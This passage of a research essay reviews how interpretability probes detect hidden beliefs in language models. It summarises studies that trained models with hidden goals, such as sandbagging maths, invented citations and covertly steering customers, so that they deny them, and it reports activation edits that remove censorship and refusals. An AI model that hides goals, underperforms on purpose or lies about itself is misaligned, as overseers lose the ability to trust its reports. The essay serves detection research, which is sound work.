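Agreement between label sources is still only indirect evidence of what a probe has learned. For a more direct test, a researcher can train a model to hold a known view and then to deny it, and check whether the probe detects that view. Retraining GPT-J on forum posts was a rough version of this test, but nobody had trained that model to withhold anything. Lie-detection research includes stricter versions, which test for hidden goals rather than opinions.

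Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B with hidden behaviours. Some invented citations on AI safety, some deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and some always treated the user as a woman, or always as a man. For each version, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the model on the edited replies without the prompt. The trained models reasoned openly about these behaviours but denied them when asked.

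Such a denial is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. For their own models, they kept only transcripts whose reasoning showed the belief, then tested whether it carried over to new tasks. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's sex. On such tasks, Qwen 3.5 models with a belief about gender acted on it 60 per cent of the time, and Qwen 3.6 models did so 78 per cent of the time.

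Lie detectors that had worked on prompted lies mostly failed here. One activation probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and another's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that reasoning to select the transcripts. The probes' AUC fell less, to 0.75 for both, so part of the failure came from where the cut-off was set rather than from how the probes ranked the transcripts.

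Hollinsworth and colleagues used the probes they had trained on factual falsehoods to test seven of these models and one of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which it sometimes did and sometimes did not. A lying model and an honest one could therefore give the same denial, and with the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the two. The most elaborate probe design separated them with an AUC of 99.5 per cent. At a cut-off set in advance, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

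This rules out that the probe was reading the words of the question or the answer. No test on ordinary opinion questions has ruled that out as cleanly. Results for the other models were more mixed. Five of the eight had an AUC between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent, and the two with beliefs about gender had 81 and 83 per cent. The median was 90.8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the earlier probes, but the training data, the probe design and the selection of test answers had all changed, so it is unclear which of these changes raised the median.

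Asking the model if it had been truthful worked about as well. This baseline, also used in the political test, takes the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes", and it had a median AUC of 91.3 per cent. The planted secrets seem to have been easy to detect. An opinion probe should be compared with the same baseline, because there is little reason to train one if a follow-up question recovers the same lean.

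The probe's one clear failure was on the maths model, where its AUC was 63 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and that the model did not necessarily believe, when asked, that it had the goal. As evidence, they report that the AUC rose to 93 per cent once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the labels less reliable as a test of the probe. A low score could mean either that the probe is bad or that the model lacks the belief, so researchers need evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the probe.

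The belief can also depend on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. A political lean might likewise appear for some users and not for others.

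The probes in this experiment detect when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal, but they don't identify the goal. A hidden goal resembles a withheld opinion in that training shapes both and the model's reply conceals both. However, a model that withholds an opinion by hedging asserts neither side, so these probes would have nothing to detect.

The design would need two copies of a model. The researcher would train one to favour the death penalty and the other to oppose it, check that each applied its view to unfamiliar tasks, such as advising a legislator on an amendment, and then train both to hedge in the same words. An opinion probe trained on other policies should then give the two copies opposite scores for the same question. This result would show that the probe can read a planted opinion, but an opinion the model learned from billions of pages of ordinary text may be represented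 differently. Cooney and colleagues raise the same limitation about planted lies.

### A probe without labels

If by-products enter through the labels, a probe trained without labels is a useful comparison. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train one, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

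The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saves the activations for both. Subtracting the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, removes most of the difference between the two words. A linear probe with a logistic output then gives each version a probability of being true, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No". Training minimises the average of

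loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second part prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of p₁ and 1 − p₂, here 0.85.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers. It also remained accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions. These wrong answers badly misled only one model, reducing the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82 per cent.

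Burns and colleagues designed the method for questions with well-defined answers, and it is harder to apply to opinions. The second part of the loss rewards confidence, so a model that leans neither way on the death penalty will still tend to get a confident score. The loss is also the same if "yes" and "no" trade places, so the method sorts questions into two groups without identifying which group the model favours. Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. For opinions, a researcher could instead include a few proposals that the model openly supports and check which group they fall into.

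Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the minimum loss. Let h be 1 for questions about crime and 0 for all others, and let p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h. Then the first part of the loss is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects crime questions therefore reaches the same loss as one that detects truth. Which one training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

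Their experiments show how easily a probe can pick up a different feature. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the resulting probes detected the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt only showed that Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's answer on companies, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

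Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the experiment where the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the probes might have detected only whether the word she used matched the word at the end of the prompt. But their general point applies especially to politics. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of different political groups, because this helps predict text on the internet. A typical Republican's opinions are about as consistent under negation as the model's own would be, so the loss can't distinguish them.

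Later work has improved the method without removing this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, and the next most prominent might not be knowledge. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether a probe remains consistent when the statement itself is reversed. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, added "Yes" and "No" to each, and trained probes on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

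One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is high when the probe accepts both a safe statement and a harmful one, or rejects both. If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one for each statement, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20. With 0.85 and 0.88, it is about 0.77. For opinions, the two statements could be "the state should abolish the death penalty" and "the state should keep the death penalty", and the index would be high if the probe had learned to agree with statements regardless of their content.

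Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the index by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 for switching between two ways of writing the pairs, so the probes were responding to the meaning of "not". But the probes were only modestly consistent. The median index among the layers that best separated safe from harmful statements was 0.41, and a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input has an index of 0.5.

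The authors say they want to measure consistency, not improve the probe. A consistent probe could still be reading Alice's opinion, or the view of whoever usually writes about the subject. The label-free probe is therefore most useful as one more row in the cross-source table. If it predicts the forced-choice labels well, the labelled probe must have learned more than the effects of forcing a choice, because the label-free probe wasn't trained on forced choices. A prominent property such as topic or sentiment could still explain the agreement.

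### Changing the opinion or changing the tone

All these tests measure what a probe can predict, but the model may not use that information. Causal tests change the activations along the probe's direction and record how the model's behaviour changes. Kim and colleagues made models write more conservative statements this way, but a model can sound more conservative without changing which policies it would choose.

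Frank's work on censorship provides an example with checkable results. Frank took the difference between the average activations for sensitive and matched prompts, scaled it to a direction v of length one, and changed each activation vector h to

h' = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along v. In three of four models, the intervention ended the censorship and produced accurate answers. The fourth often generated made-up historical events instead. Control interventions along sentiment, formality and random directions suggested that the effect was specific to the political direction.

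The strength of the intervention complicates the interpretation. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8. The part of h' along v is (1 − α) times the original, so α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. A researcher who used the same strength on an opinion would risk creating the opposite opinion instead of removing the original.

Researchers have to measure the behaviour directly, because internal changes don't always change the model's answer. Frank identified an attention head in Phi-4-mini that appeared to trigger refusals. Disabling it weakened the signal in several later heads but left all 30 test refusals in place. Changing 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 18. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on a whole group of heads prevented only one refusal out of 30.

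Frank could compare the new answers with historical facts. For opinions, the researcher needs measurements that a change of tone or manner would not affect. The simplest method is to ask about a policy twice, with one statement for it and one against it. In this invented example, agreement runs from −1 to +1, and the last two columns are half the difference and half the sum of the two answers.

| Intervention | "Abolish the death penalty" | "Keep the death penalty" | Lean towards abolition | Habit of agreeing |
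|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Direction X | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Direction Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both directions raise agreement with abolition from 0.4 to 0.7. X does this by strengthening the model's lean towards abolition, and Y by making the model more agreeable. A researcher who measured only agreement with abolition would treat the two directions as equivalent.

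To separate opinion from tone, the researcher can have the model choose between two bills written in the same neutral style, or divide a fixed budget between executions and life imprisonment. This avoids the risk that a judge model reading essays will mistake harsh language for support. The researcher should also ask the model what share of Republicans favour the death penalty and how many executions took place in a given year. If those answers change along with the choices, the direction affects political content in general and not just the model's own opinion.

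Removing a direction is a better test of an existing lean than adding it, because adding it can create a new lean. For this test, h should be measured from its average over many neutral questions, so that zero represents the neutral average. With α = 1, a model that picked "oppose" 80 per cent of the time should then move towards an even split. If it stays at 80 per cent, the probe may have been reading a by-product of the lean. But the model could also carry the same lean in other directions or rebuild it in later layers, so the researcher should repeat the removal at several layers before rejecting the probe.
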